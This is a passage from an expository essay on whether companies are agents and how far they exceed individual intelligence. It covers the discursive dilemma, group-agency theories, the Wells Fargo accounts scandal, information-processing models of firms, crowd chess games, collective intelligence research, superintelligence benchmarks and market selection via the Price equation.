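- **Universal domain.** The rule gives a result for every combination of opinions that the members might have, provided that each member's own opinions are rational.
- **Anonymity.** The rule treats members equally, so if two directors swapped all their opinions, the board's judgements would stay the same.
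- **Systematicity.** The board's judgement on a claim depends only on what the members think of that claim, and in the same way for every claim. If two votes are enough to accept that the danger is serious, two votes are enough to accept the purchase.

They call a set of judgements rational if it is complete (includes each claim under discussion or its negation), consistent (never includes both) and deductively closed (includes any claim under discussion that follows from others in the set). According to their theorem, no rule that meets the three conditions can guarantee that the group's judgements are rational. This holds for any group of two or more people who must judge two separate claims and whether both are true.

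List's proof is short. P is the claim that the danger is serious, and Q is the claim that the device works. A and B accept P, A and C accept Q, and B and C accept that P and Q are not both true. Each claim has two supporters, and by anonymity it doesn't matter who they are, so by systematicity the board must treat all three claims alike. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that P and Q are both true, which implies P, a claim it has not accepted.

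The same reasoning works for larger boards with an odd number of members. We can add directors in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, so that each pair adds one vote for and one vote against each of the three claims. On a board with an even number of members, half can accept that P and Q are both true while the other half deny it. The board must then accept both positions, which is contradictory, or neither, which leaves the question undecided. The theorem therefore also covers two-thirds and unanimity rules, and even a rule under which the minority wins.

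A board has to give up one of the conditions or accept less than full rationality. It could hope that discussion brings the directors' opinions into line. List showed that this can work if an odd number of directors can be arranged in a row so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority's judgements then match those of the director in the middle, so they are consistent. But A, B and C can't be arranged this way, and discussion may not change their minds.

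Alternatively, the board could give up anonymity and let the chair decide. List and Pettit suggest that many organisations do something similar when they rely on directors to keep the organisation's position coherent whatever the other members think, though shareholders can still revolt. Or the board could require a large majority and accept that it will sometimes have no opinion. With k claims to judge, a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k of the votes rules out contradictions. The sawmill's board has three directors and three claims, so it would need more than two-thirds of the votes, which means all three. The directors aren't unanimous on any claim, so the board would form no judgement and the saws would stay as they are.

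Premise-based voting gives up systematicity, since the board votes on some claims and deduces the others. This works well if the directors agree on which claims are the premises, but they may not. A director who is sure that the device is a waste of money might start from that and infer that the danger can't be very serious.

The problem also arises when a group votes on connected questions at different times. List and Pettit describe a political party that decides in January to cut taxes and in June to increase defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier decisions affect the answer. A company is in the same position if its board has approved lower prices and higher wages and must now set a profit target. A different majority may favour each of these, but no lender would trust the resulting budget if the figures don't add up. To produce a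 consistent budget, the board will sometimes have to overrule a majority of its members on at least one of these questions.

### From consistent judgements to agency

Consistency is not enough for agency, since a spreadsheet could carry out premise-based voting. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives a fuller test, which builds on his 2011 book with Pettit. An agent must have states that represent how things are, which serve as beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as goals. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. List's example is that he wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes there to get it.

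By this test, the sawmill seems to qualify as a group agent. Its accident reports and sales forecasts represent how things are, its budget and safety policy set out what it is trying to achieve, and its purchasing clerk can order the device. If an inspector finds that the device fails in cold weather, the report reaches the board and the company may cancel the order. A crowd of pedestrians has no such system. List also excludes strikers and villagers working on a shared project, because the agents are still the individuals, even if they share an intention. A company can still qualify when its members disagree, as long as we need to treat it as an agent to explain what it does.

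List argues that group agents really exist and are not just a figure of speech. He starts from the social sciences, where economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents. A profit-maximising firm, he remarks, may fit the economist's model of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does. He argues that if we cannot explain something's behaviour without supposing that it has a certain property, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property, just as we have for believing in gravity. He connects this with Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can usefully and extensively predict this way is an agent.

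List's argument depends on why we cannot explain a firm's behaviour without assuming that it has goals. Physicists can predict the path of a ray of light by assuming that it takes the quickest route, but they don't conclude that light has a goal, because they can also explain the path without that assumption. Economists who assume that a firm maximises profit may likewise be using a shortcut. If they need it only because nobody can observe every employee precisely, List's argument has the same limit as Hoel's, and does not show that describing the firm adds anything to a perfect description of its people.

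*The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, an article about large publicly traded corporations, objects that the arguments of French, Pettit and others show, at best, agency in small groups inside a corporation, not in the corporation itself. The discursive dilemma is open to this objection because it concerns a committee. A realist about group agents can answer that the board's judgements govern everyone else, since the purchasing clerk orders what the board approves. That is true of many purchases. Whether the board's judgements also govern how thousands of people in hundreds of branches treat customers is an empirical question, and in some companies they plainly do not.

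Pettit goes further in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*. He argues that corporations are "conversable" agents, meaning roughly that other people can reason with them and hold them to what they have said, and that any such agent is fit to be held responsible for its actions. The directors' decision about the device shows why consistency matters to him. A lender, inspector or injured worker can reason with a company only if it has to give reasons for its decisions and can't withdraw them whenever a different majority forms.

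### Individuals acting in roles

Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher of action, thinks that we can keep all our ordinary talk about what institutions do without accepting that institutional agents exist. Bratman, in a review of Ludwig's *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, explains the view through one of Ludwig's examples, the US Supreme Court's ruling in 1896 that segregation was constitutional. For Ludwig, saying that the Court made this ruling means that there was a ruling whose agents were all the members of the Court at that time and nobody else. The word "Court" identifies which people acted and in what role, without naming an additional agent.

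The analysis has to include Justice Harlan despite his dissent, presumably because he took part in the vote that made the ruling. It is harder to see how it includes Justice Brewer, who did not take part.

In Ludwig's account, a set of rules makes someone a member, provided that enough people in the relevant population accept the rules and intend to follow them together. Such rules also create roles and allow a group to act through a representative. When a spokesperson announces a company's policy, the members make the announcement through her. Ludwig could treat the decision about the electrocution guard in the same way. The three employees agreed to let their votes on the premises settle the matter, they followed the rule, and together they gave up their pay rise. None of them believes this was the right decision, and on his view nothing else believes it either.

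Bratman, a leading theorist of shared action, finds some of the results odd. Ludwig proposes that a corporation's members are its shareholders. So when the sawmill buys a device, the buyers include a pensioner who owns ten shares and has never heard of the device, but not the manager who signed the order, unless she also owns shares. People who do their jobs only for the money cause a similar problem. A judge who cares only about her salary doesn't intend the court to function, so by Ludwig's definition she is not a member of the state whose laws she applies. Bratman suggests widening the definition to include people who follow the rules for their own reasons, if supporters of the institution have set up those reasons, for example by paying salaries. This change seems sensible, and it is needed more for companies than for courts.

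These difficulties concern who the members are, and a better definition might remove them without assuming a group agent. Ludwig also argues separately that institutions cannot be agents. He holds that a belief makes sense only as part of a large web of other beliefs and desires. Someone who thinks that a saw is dangerous must also have views about fingers, blades and pain. A committee has no such web, and Ludwig writes that its mind "can really be quite empty except for a handful of thoughts".

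List and Pettit agree that an agent needs a web of attitudes, but think that some groups build one by keeping their judgements consistent. Bratman asks whether every agent needs a web as rich as a human's. He also points out that explaining something in terms of its parts does not show that it doesn't exist. Many philosophers explain a person's action as a process in which beliefs and desires cause movements, and they don't conclude that nobody ever acts. Similarly, Ludwig may have explained what it is for a company to act without showing that companies don't act.

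Ludwig's remark about emptiness is convincing for a committee that meets twice to award a prize, but less so for a car maker, whose forecasts, designs, contracts and safety records run to millions of pages and have to be consistent enough with each other for the cars to work. Nobody there has checked that they are all consistent, though, and some of them surely aren't.

### Members who vote strategically

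In *Against Corporate Responsibility*, the philosopher Lars Moen (2023) accepts the logic of the discursive dilemma but argues that people vote strategically and so keep control of the judgements their group forms. Suppose the sawmill uses premise-based voting, and B cares only about stopping the purchase. B thinks the danger is serious but votes that it is slight, because saying otherwise would favour the purchase. C sincerely votes the same way, and they outvote A. The company does not buy the device, the same result as under conclusion-based voting. Premise-based voting was supposed to let the company reach a conclusion that most directors reject, but B's one dishonest vote prevented this. B did not have to guess how the others would vote, because voting no on a premise can never make the purchase more likely.

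Strategic voting can also leave a company with a belief that nobody holds. Suppose the directors add a third premise, that the company can afford the device. All three now think the danger is serious, but B doubts that the device works and C doubts that the company can afford it. If they vote honestly, every premise gets a majority and the company buys the device. To prevent this, B and C vote against all three premises. The minutes then record the board's view that the danger is slight, though all three directors think it is serious.

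The company's official belief here differs from what every director believes, but this hardly suggests a group mind, because explaining how the false statement got into the minutes requires knowing what B and C wanted. The case also makes the intentional stance less useful, since we normally predict an agent's beliefs from the evidence it has, and here the evidence plainly contradicted the official belief. Still, a foreman who reads the minutes may leave the saws unguarded as a result. A realist can say that the company has a false belief and acts on it, and that people also believe what suits them.

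A better realist reply is that some directors vote honestly, because they want the company to get things right or because their colleagues would think less of them if they were caught lying. When they do, the choice of rule makes a difference that their preferences alone do not explain. Realists therefore need to show that members are honest often enough for the rules to matter. The theorem doesn't show this, because it takes the members' judgements as given.

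Moen also has to explain why most of a large company's judgements do not come from people voting on a question they all understand. For example, an engineer might estimate how often accidents happen, a laboratory might test the device, and someone in finance might enter both figures into a formula that another person wrote years ago. If the result favours buying the device, it may be a conclusion that nobody has considered yet, let alone schemed to bring about. The engineer could still exaggerate the danger because she wants the device, much as departments ask for bigger budgets than they need. But she has less control over the result than a director with one vote in three, and she may not know what the laboratory found.

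The same results can support opposite conclusions. Moen (2024), in *Collective agency and positive political theory*, observes that political theorists who model politics as the choices of rational individuals usually take aggregation problems to show that groups are not rational decision-makers and so cannot be agents. List and Pettit take them to show that we need group agents to explain how groups behave. Each side seems to have a different kind of group in mind. A board that votes on each question separately and never notices that its decisions conflict is a poor candidate for agency, while a board that regularly finds and resolves such conflicts, by a rule its members follow honestly, is a much better one.

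### Which goal is the company's?

Companies' goals are harder to identify than their beliefs, because "what the company wants" can refer to the goal it announces, to what its managers want for themselves and for the firm, or to the goal that best predicts what it will do. These may be much the same in a small bakery whose owners love bread, but they differed at Wells Fargo, the American bank.

In its published statement of values, the bank promised to satisfy customers' financial needs and help them succeed financially. Its branch managers wanted to earn bonuses and keep their jobs, and both depended on how many accounts, cards and other products their staff sold. The bank aimed for eight products per household. Its chief executive, John Stumpf, said the number was eight because it rhymed with "great". In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to federal regulators and the city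 of Los Angeles, after staff had opened about two million deposit and credit-card accounts that customers may not have authorised. Some staff had invented email addresses for customers or moved customers' money into the new accounts without asking.

The bank's stated goal was a very poor predictor of how its branches behaved, and profit was not much better for these particular accounts. Only about 85,000 of the roughly 1.5 million suspect deposit accounts had produced any fees. Those fees came to some $2 million, while the bank earned more than $20 billion in 2015. The goal of opening more accounts best predicts what the branches did. Competition may still make profit a good predictor of what most companies do most of the time, and the pursuit of profit probably explains why the bank's executives wanted to sell more products to each customer.

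An individualist can explain most of this without attributing any goals to the bank. Managers set targets, staff feared for their jobs, and opening a false account was easier than finding a willing customer. But the targets mattered more than the particular people. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years for such conduct, and the conduct continued.

Those dismissals also make it harder to see the bank as a single agent. One part of the bank was rewarding staff for opening more accounts while another was sacking them for how they did it. List could reply that a group agent, like a person, can have conflicting desires. But the pursuit of more accounts is clearest in the branches and the managers above them, which fits the objection that groups within a large corporation are better candidates for agency than the whole. The bank abolished its product sales targets within weeks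 of the settlement. Its stated goal remained the same, and its managers presumably still wanted bonuses, but opening more accounts was no longer the best guess about what its branches would try to do.

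## How much smarter than a person is a company?

A company can have clear goals and still be bad at reaching them. It may be far more capable than a person at some tasks and no better at others, depending largely on how far its people can divide up the work and how well they can combine the results.

### Designing an aircraft and playing Go

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared companies with superintelligences task by task. He wrote that the best passenger aircraft Boeing can design is probably far better than the best that any one of its engineers could design. But if a company the size of Microsoft had played the board game Go in 2010, it would not have played much better than its strongest player alone, so it would have lost to the world champion. If it had hired the champion, it would have played exactly as well as the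 champion.

Hundreds of engineers can work on an aircraft at once because the wing team needs to know only a few things about the landing gear, such as its weight and where it attaches. A Go player can't hand one corner of the board to a colleague this way, because a good move there may depend on stones everywhere else, and nobody can fully prepare the next move until the opponent has replied.

The date in the example matters because a company can now win at Go or the strategy game StarCraft II by running a program. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. By 2019 its program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human StarCraft II players. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counts an organisation's computers as part of it, and argues that its cognitive power is therefore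 not limited to what fits inside its members' skulls. That is reasonable, but it means a company can become superhuman at Go just by buying a superhuman Go program. To find out what organisation itself adds, we have to look at companies in which people do the thinking.

Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. In his view, companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their own chief executive. He offers no data for this, and it would be hard to collect any, because a strategy looks much more obviously bad once it has failed. As indirect evidence, he points out that very few companies run internal prediction markets, where employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready by June, and the prices combine what they know. He suggests that this may be because the forecasts often embarrass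 overconfident managers, which would mean that some companies prefer not to gather what their employees know.

### More work per day, but no faster reply

Specialisation lets a company be about as good at each part of a job as its best specialist in that part, and no single person could be that good at all of them. An engineer who has spent twenty years on landing gear, for example, knows more about it than someone designing a whole aircraft alone would have time to learn.

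A company also gets more done because people work in parallel. If a translator needs a week for each chapter of a forty-chapter novel, an agency with forty translators can finish the book in a week, plus the time needed to make details such as names consistent across chapters. But if a customer calls to ask what one sentence means, the agency can't answer faster than a single translator could, and will probably be slower because the call has to reach someone who knows the language.

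Engineers distinguish throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to handle a single request. A company can have enormous throughput, but its latency can't be lower than that of the people handling the request. Similarly, a commenter on *Intelligence explosion in organizations* says that adding computers works well for processing more data in independent pieces, but less well for processing the same data sooner.

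Most large tasks include some steps that have to happen in order, which limits how much adding people can speed them up. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, describes this limit. If a share s of the work is sequential and P people divide the rest evenly, they finish 1/(s + (1 − s)/P) times as fast as one person. When a tenth of the work is sequential, 100 people finish about nine times as fast, and no number of people can finish more than ten times as fast. This assumes that coordinating them takes no time.

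### Adding up a thousand figures

Even a task that seems easy to divide has a sequential part, because someone has to combine the results. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), the economist Radner worked out how quickly a firm could do this. He treated managers as processors of limited capacity and looked for the networks that give the shortest delay for a given number of managers.

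Suppose a supermarket chain wants the total of yesterday's sales in its 1,000 shops. In one step, a clerk can read one figure and add it to her running total. Alone, she needs 1,000 steps. If 100 clerks share the work, each first adds up ten figures, which takes ten steps. They then pair off, and one clerk in each pair reads the other's subtotal and adds it to her own. Repeating this leaves 50 subtotals, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1, which takes seven more steps, for a total of 17.

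In general, the shortest time for P people to combine N items is

⌊N/P⌋ + ⌈log₂(P + N mod P)⌉ steps

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and N mod P is the remainder when N is divided by P. The first term covers the time when everyone is reading raw figures. That leaves P subtotals plus any remaining figures, and each step can at best halve the number of separate items.

| Clerks | Steps to add 1,000 figures | Times as fast as one clerk |
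|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 104 | 10 |
| 100 | 17 | 59 |
| 250 | 12 | 83 |
| 500 | 11 | 91 |

The first hundred clerks save 983 steps, and the next four hundred save six. Adding more clerks after that would save none, because even with one clerk for each shop's figure, they would need one step to read the figures and ten more to combine them.

Speed depends on how the clerks are arranged as well as how many there are. *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) compares Radner's fastest network with a flat hierarchy, in which one top manager combines everyone else's results. If our 100 clerks all report to a boss who adds up none of the raw figures herself, she has to read their subtotals one after another. The job then takes 110 steps instead of 17, even though it uses one more person.

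Radner's fastest network also differs from an ordinary management pyramid. Van Zandt (1994) explains in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* that in the efficient networks every manager, including the one at the top, handles the same amount of raw data, and a manager can have direct subordinates of different ranks. This saves time because the higher managers process data instead of waiting for the first reports from below. Real chief executives rarely process raw data, perhaps because their time costs more than a clerk's, whereas Radner's processors are all alike.

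The model also makes other assumptions that favor companies, including that nobody makes mistakes and that sending a result to a colleague takes no time (Cukrowski, 1995, *An Economic Analysis of Numerical Data Processing in the Firm*). It applies only to operations in which the order and grouping of the items don't matter, such as adding figures or finding the largest. Deciding whether to buy a competitor isn't such an operation, because the merits of its factories depend on what happens to its debts, and separate summaries of the two may leave out how they interact. The model probably underestimates the delay for such decisions.

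Schulte and Grüner drop the assumption that people don't make mistakes. Their managers must choose exactly one option from several, whereas Sah and Stiglitz's reviewers could accept any number of projects. The managers look for the best option by comparing two at a time, and sometimes they reject the better one. Suppose a firm has 16 applicants for a job and each comparison has a 10% chance of going wrong. One manager who goes through the pile, keeping whichever applicant seems better each time, ends up with the best of the 16 about 46% of the time. Eight managers in Radner's network, who start with two applicants each, find the best one about 66% of the time, and they take 5 steps instead of 16.

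The network does better because each applicant has to survive only four comparisons. In the single manager's pile, the best applicant may face as many as fifteen if she is near the top. So in this model the network is both faster and more accurate. This result depends on the managers making independent mistakes and having a 10% error rate however close the two applicants are. Real managers probably go wrong more often when two applicants are nearly equal, but those mistakes also do the firm less harm.

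### Knowing more, but later

In these examples the facts stay still while people process them. But shoppers change their minds, and by the time a large firm has combined its reports, they may describe last month's shoppers. Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, study a firm that is trying to track a quantity such as demand, which drifts at random. Each report is a noisy measurement, so averaging more of them gives a more accurate picture, but also an older one. In the simplest version of their model, where managers cost nothing and the firm collects new reports in every period, the average squared error is

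(noise)/n + (volatility) · ⌈log₂ n⌉

Here n is the number of reports, noise is the variance of the error in a single report, and volatility is the variance of the change in demand from one period to the next. Suppose the noise is 20. If volatility is 1, the firm does best with 16 reports, which give an error of 5.25. If volatility is 4, it does best with only 4, because the delay in combining 16 adds more error than the extra reports remove. If volatility is 25, it does best to act on a single report. Meagher and colleagues find that when managers draw salaries, a small staff is also best if conditions hardly change, since a few people can keep up, while a large staff is best at intermediate rates of change.

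According to *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999), a growing organisation can spread its risks and share information and costs, but processing delays crowd out recent information.

A firm can avoid some of the delay by letting lower levels decide. In one of Van Zandt's models, a central office that allocates stock directly to 64 shops uses data 10 periods old. If the firm forms eight divisions of eight shops, each division can move stock between its own shops using data only 7 periods old. The central office must wait for the divisions' summaries, so it allocates stock between divisions using data 14 periods old. The firm as a whole usually does better, though the people at the top know less about what is happening today. This may partly explain why a company can look slow and ill-informed to people who deal with its headquarters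 but competent to those who deal with a branch.

### The best of a thousand ideas

Some problems can't be divided because they need a single good idea. A company can still ask everyone for one and choose the best. Suppose the quality of a person's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of them fall between 80 and 120. If people's ideas are independent and someone can always tell which is best, the best idea scores about 111 on average with two people, 150 with a hundred and 165 with a thousand.

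A thousand people thus do better than one person, whose ideas would reach 165 less than once in a thousand tries. But the returns diminish quickly. The last 900 of the thousand people add about 15 points, and a million people would reach only about 197. The result also depends heavily on how much ideas vary. With a standard deviation of 10, the gains are half as large, and a thousand people reach only 132.

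Both assumptions are too kind to companies. People who trained at the same universities, read the same reports and sit in the same meetings tend to have similar ideas. And someone has to pick the winner, usually a manager who can't be sure which idea is best. We can include both problems in one formula:

expected quality = 100 + 20 · r · √(1 − ρ) · m(n)

The best of n people's independent ideas is, on average, m(n) standard deviations better than the mean, where m(n) is 0.56 for two people and 3.24 for a thousand. The correlation between different people's ideas is ρ. The judge's accuracy, r, is the correlation between how good the ideas seem to her and how good they are compared with one another. If r is 0, her choice is no better than a random one.

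| People | Independent ideas, perfect judge | Similar ideas (ρ = 0.5), perfect judge | Independent ideas, fallible judge (r = 0.5) | Similar ideas, fallible judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 106 | 104 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 115 | 111 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 125 | 118 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 132 | 123 |

The best idea from a hundred people who think independently is better than the best idea from a thousand who think alike. When people think alike and their ideas are also judged imperfectly, a thousand people do only about as well as five independent people with a perfect judge. The values of 0.5 are only illustrative, since nobody knows the right ones for a typical company, and they must differ greatly between, say, a laboratory and an advertising agency.

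Solutions to some problems are easy to judge. Most people can tell when a safe opens, even if they could never have found the combination. It is much harder to tell from a proposal whether a new shop will succeed, and judging the proposal takes much of the same knowledge as writing a good one. In the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, a professional commentator thought the program's 37th move was a mistake, but it helped win the game. A committee of strong players would very probably have rejected that move if an employee had suggested it.

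Companies have ways around this. They can open one shop before opening fifty, and judge the idea by its sales. They can also combine ideas, which the model leaves out because it treats each idea as finished when it arrives. A reader commenting on AISafety.info's article about corporations goes further, arguing that organising human-level minds cleverly enough could reproduce the depth of a greater one. Airliners give this some support, because each one combines thousands of good ideas from individual people into something beyond any of them. That works when people can test the parts separately. It is much less clear that any way of organising average physicists would have produced general relativity, and the reader does not explain how it could be done.

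### The World at the chessboard

A chess game can directly test how well a crowd handles a problem that is hard to divide. From June to October 1999, world champion Garry Kasparov played one online game, hosted by Microsoft, against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The World had a day to vote on each move and could read recommendations from four young players, including fifteen-year-old Irina Krush. Kasparov won after 62 moves.

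Yudkowsky cites Kasparov's game against 50,000 people in support of his claim about Go, and it fits, since the crowd failed to win. But most of them would have lost to Kasparov quickly if they had played him individually, and together they gave him a long and difficult game. The crowd played far better than its average member, though not better than the best player in the world. Much of its strength came from Krush, who co-ordinated analysis with other strong players on the game's message board. Late in the game, one of her recommendations did not reach the voters in time, and they chose a weaker move.

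In 2025 the World did better, drawing with Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated chess player. More than 143,000 people played him on Chess.com, again in a single game with a vote on each move and a day for each side to decide. They played freestyle chess, in which the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. Chess.com had predicted an easy win for Carlsen. The game ran from 4 April to 19 May, when the World forced the draw by repeatedly checking Carlsen's king. A year earlier, the former champion Viswanathan Anand had beaten a crowd of nearly 70,000 on the same site.

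Three games can't show that larger crowds play better, and much else had changed since 1999. By 2025 a free program on a phone could beat any human player. Even a few voters who consulted one and persuaded others could have raised the standard of play considerably, and no organiser could check whether any of 143,000 people at home were doing so.

The games are also a poor model of how a company makes decisions. A firm that wanted to beat Kasparov would hire Krush and a few grandmasters, pay others to check their analysis, and let one person decide, rather than let 50,000 volunteers vote. This would probably have avoided the World's worst moves. But the World had a clear aim, a complete view of the board and a whole day for every move, and its members had no careers to protect. Managers seldom have all of these advantages. The games do show that when a problem can't be divided up, a large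 group can do much better than its average member but still struggle to beat the best individual.

### Are some groups better at everything?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a general factor of intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), the psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues tested whether the same is true of groups. They put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five and gave the groups tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation over limited resources.

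Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. A single factor, which Woolley and her colleagues called c, accounted for 43% of the variation in the first of their two studies and 44% in the second. It correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and the intelligence of its most intelligent member (0.19). It correlated more strongly with the members' average skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26) and the proportion of women (0.23). The strongest correlation, −0.41, was with how unequally the members shared the talking, so groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended to score worse.

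The psychologists Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson disputed this in 2017. They reanalysed data from this and later studies, and argued that a general factor explained little of how groups did on many of the tasks. They also pointed out that differences in effort could look like a general ability. If a few groups don't try, they will do badly at everything, and scores on all the tasks will rise and fall together even if c doesn't exist. Also in 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no support for the claims about turn-taking or the number of women.

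The largest analysis so far, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), supports Woolley. Christoph Riedl and colleagues combined 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and again found a general factor. How members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. The proportion of women also predicted it, which the researchers attributed to women's higher average scores on social perceptiveness. Woolley and one of her co-authors from 2010 worked on the analysis, so it is not an independent replication. It now looks fairly likely that some general factor exists, but its size and its relation to individual IQ remain in dispute.

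We can learn little from these results about how much smarter a company is than a person. The c factor ranks groups against one another, so a group could have the highest c in the sample and still do worse than its best member would have done alone. The groups were also small, and most consisted of strangers who spent at most a few hours together. They couldn't hire or dismiss members, and they had no routines inherited from earlier members. If taking equal turns to speak helps four people solve puzzles, that is hardly evidence that it would help a company of 40,000. It might still help a board of directors, which is similar in size to the groups studied.

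### A bar set above large organisations

Large organisations can do so much more than individuals that some AI researchers now use them as the standard a superintelligence would have to beat. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines "artificial general intelligence" as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" as one that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every field of human activity.

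One proposed comparison is between a superintelligence and tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. The superintelligence should reliably do better than the group and work perhaps ten or more times faster. If the group had 30,000 experts, the superintelligence would do more than 300,000 person-years of work in a single year.

The experts have only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Without a limit like this, the definition would be self-defeating, because a group with enough time could build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues considered a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent only if adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference. They decided against it, partly because it suggests that people would be obsolete, even though someone would still have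 to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

Genewein and colleagues use "collective" to mean the best that a large and well-coordinated group, recruited from the whole human population, could hypothetically achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group". The standard for Go is therefore roughly the human world champion, and the standard for airliner design is something like an ideal version of Boeing. The definition requires superhuman performance across the board, so a system that beats every company at design but loses to a human strategist would not qualify. A few spectacular results would not be enough either, such as those of the AI runs mentioned in the report, which constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow and moved a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

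No existing company comes close to the group of experts that a superintelligence has to beat in this comparison. A large firm may employ tens of thousands of experts, but it splits them between many products, and they spend much of their time waiting for one another's reports. Its best strategist may work in a department that nobody consults. The group in the comparison is like a company with none of these problems. The superintelligence would also have to answer about ten times as fast, which no company can do by hiring more people.

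## What does competition for profit select for?

A company's abilities don't determine what it will use them for. Its managers may want bonuses, growth, a quiet life or the respect of their town. Many economists think these motives matter less than they seem to, because a firm that keeps losing money will close whatever its managers wanted. If they are right, competition can make companies act as if they had a goal that nobody in them holds. People who compare companies to machines with the wrong goal rely heavily on this idea, so their argument depends on how strongly markets select, and for what.

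### Profit without anyone aiming at it

Managers can't just pick the most profitable plan, because they don't know how their plans will turn out. One plan may have a higher average profit than another but a greater risk of loss, so "maximum profit" doesn't identify which to choose. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Alchian (1950) therefore looked at what happens to firms after they have chosen. Those that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, however they reached their decisions. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, not make the largest possible profit, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners are loafing.

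Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be travelling the next day, even though none of the travellers knew. He applied the same reasoning to wages. When wages rise, firms that already had fewer workers per machine end up with lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The average firm then uses less labour, even if every businessman truthfully says that he has not changed the size of his workforce.

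Milton Friedman went further in a 1953 essay, arguing that firms behave as if they knew all their costs and customers and were maximising their expected returns. He compared them to the leaves on a tree, which are denser on the sunny side as if each leaf had worked out where it would get the most light, though leaves simply grow better in the sun. A firm whose habits or guesses happen to match profit-maximising behaviour will prosper and expand, while other firms will lose resources. Friedman concluded that economists could assume profit maximisation without checking how managers think.

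Alchian was more cautious, because markets can select only among things that somebody has tried. He compared a firm that learns by trial and error to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (2008), a study of Alchian's early intellectual life, remarks that evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation both claim his paper. Both have some reason to, since he kept the standard tools for predicting what industries will do but dropped the assumption that managers use them.

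He also warned against inferring skill from long survival. In an example from the mathematician Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. About a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if the players leave the game to their heirs. We therefore can't tell whether a hundred-year-old firm owes its age to good management unless we know how many firms started with it.

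Three different processes could reduce an industry's use of labour after a wage rise. One manager might calculate that a machine is now cheaper than two workers, and buy one. Another might try a machine, or copy a rival who has one, and keep it because the accounts improve. A third might change nothing and go bankrupt. The industry's average use of labour could fall by the same amount in each case, but only the first process requires a manager to aim at profit. The second requires only that the manager recognise success, and the third requires neither. The remedies also differ. Persuading managers to care about something besides profit would change what the first one does, but it would not save the third, whose customers would go to firms with lower costs.

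### What selection needs

Selection can change an industry only if firms differ, if the differences affect how much they grow or how long they last, and if firms keep their ways of working or pass them on. The routines that Nelson and Winter described are one way of keeping them. The American scientist George Price combined these conditions in an equation, which in one common form is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w · Δz)/w̄

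Here z is some trait of a firm, z̄ is its average across the industry, w is the factor by which a firm grows in a year, and w̄ is the average growth factor. The average of a trait can change for two reasons. The first term, a covariance, measures whether firms with more of the trait grow faster or slower than others. The second term measures how the trait changes within firms. If all firms have the same z, or all grow at the same rate, the first term is zero.

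Suppose an industry contains careful firms, which grow 5% a year, and corner-cutting firms, which skip some safety tests and grow 10% a year. Each type starts with half the sales. Let z be 1 for corner-cutters and 0 for careful firms, so that z̄ is the corner-cutters' share of sales. In the first year, the covariance between z and the growth factor is 0.0125. Dividing it by the average growth factor, 1.075, gives a rise of 1.2 percentage points in the corner-cutters' share. That share reaches 72% after 20 years and 90% after 47, without any firm changing its practices.

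If 5% of each type switch to the other every year, perhaps because new managers arrive with different habits, the corner-cutters' share settles at 60%. At that point, their faster growth adds 1.1 points a year and switching removes the same amount, because more corner-cutters than careful firms switch. Selection has much less effect than it did without switching, even though the growth rates have not changed.

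| Share of each type that switches every year | Where the corner-cutters' share settles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 55% |

### Do firms copy themselves well enough?
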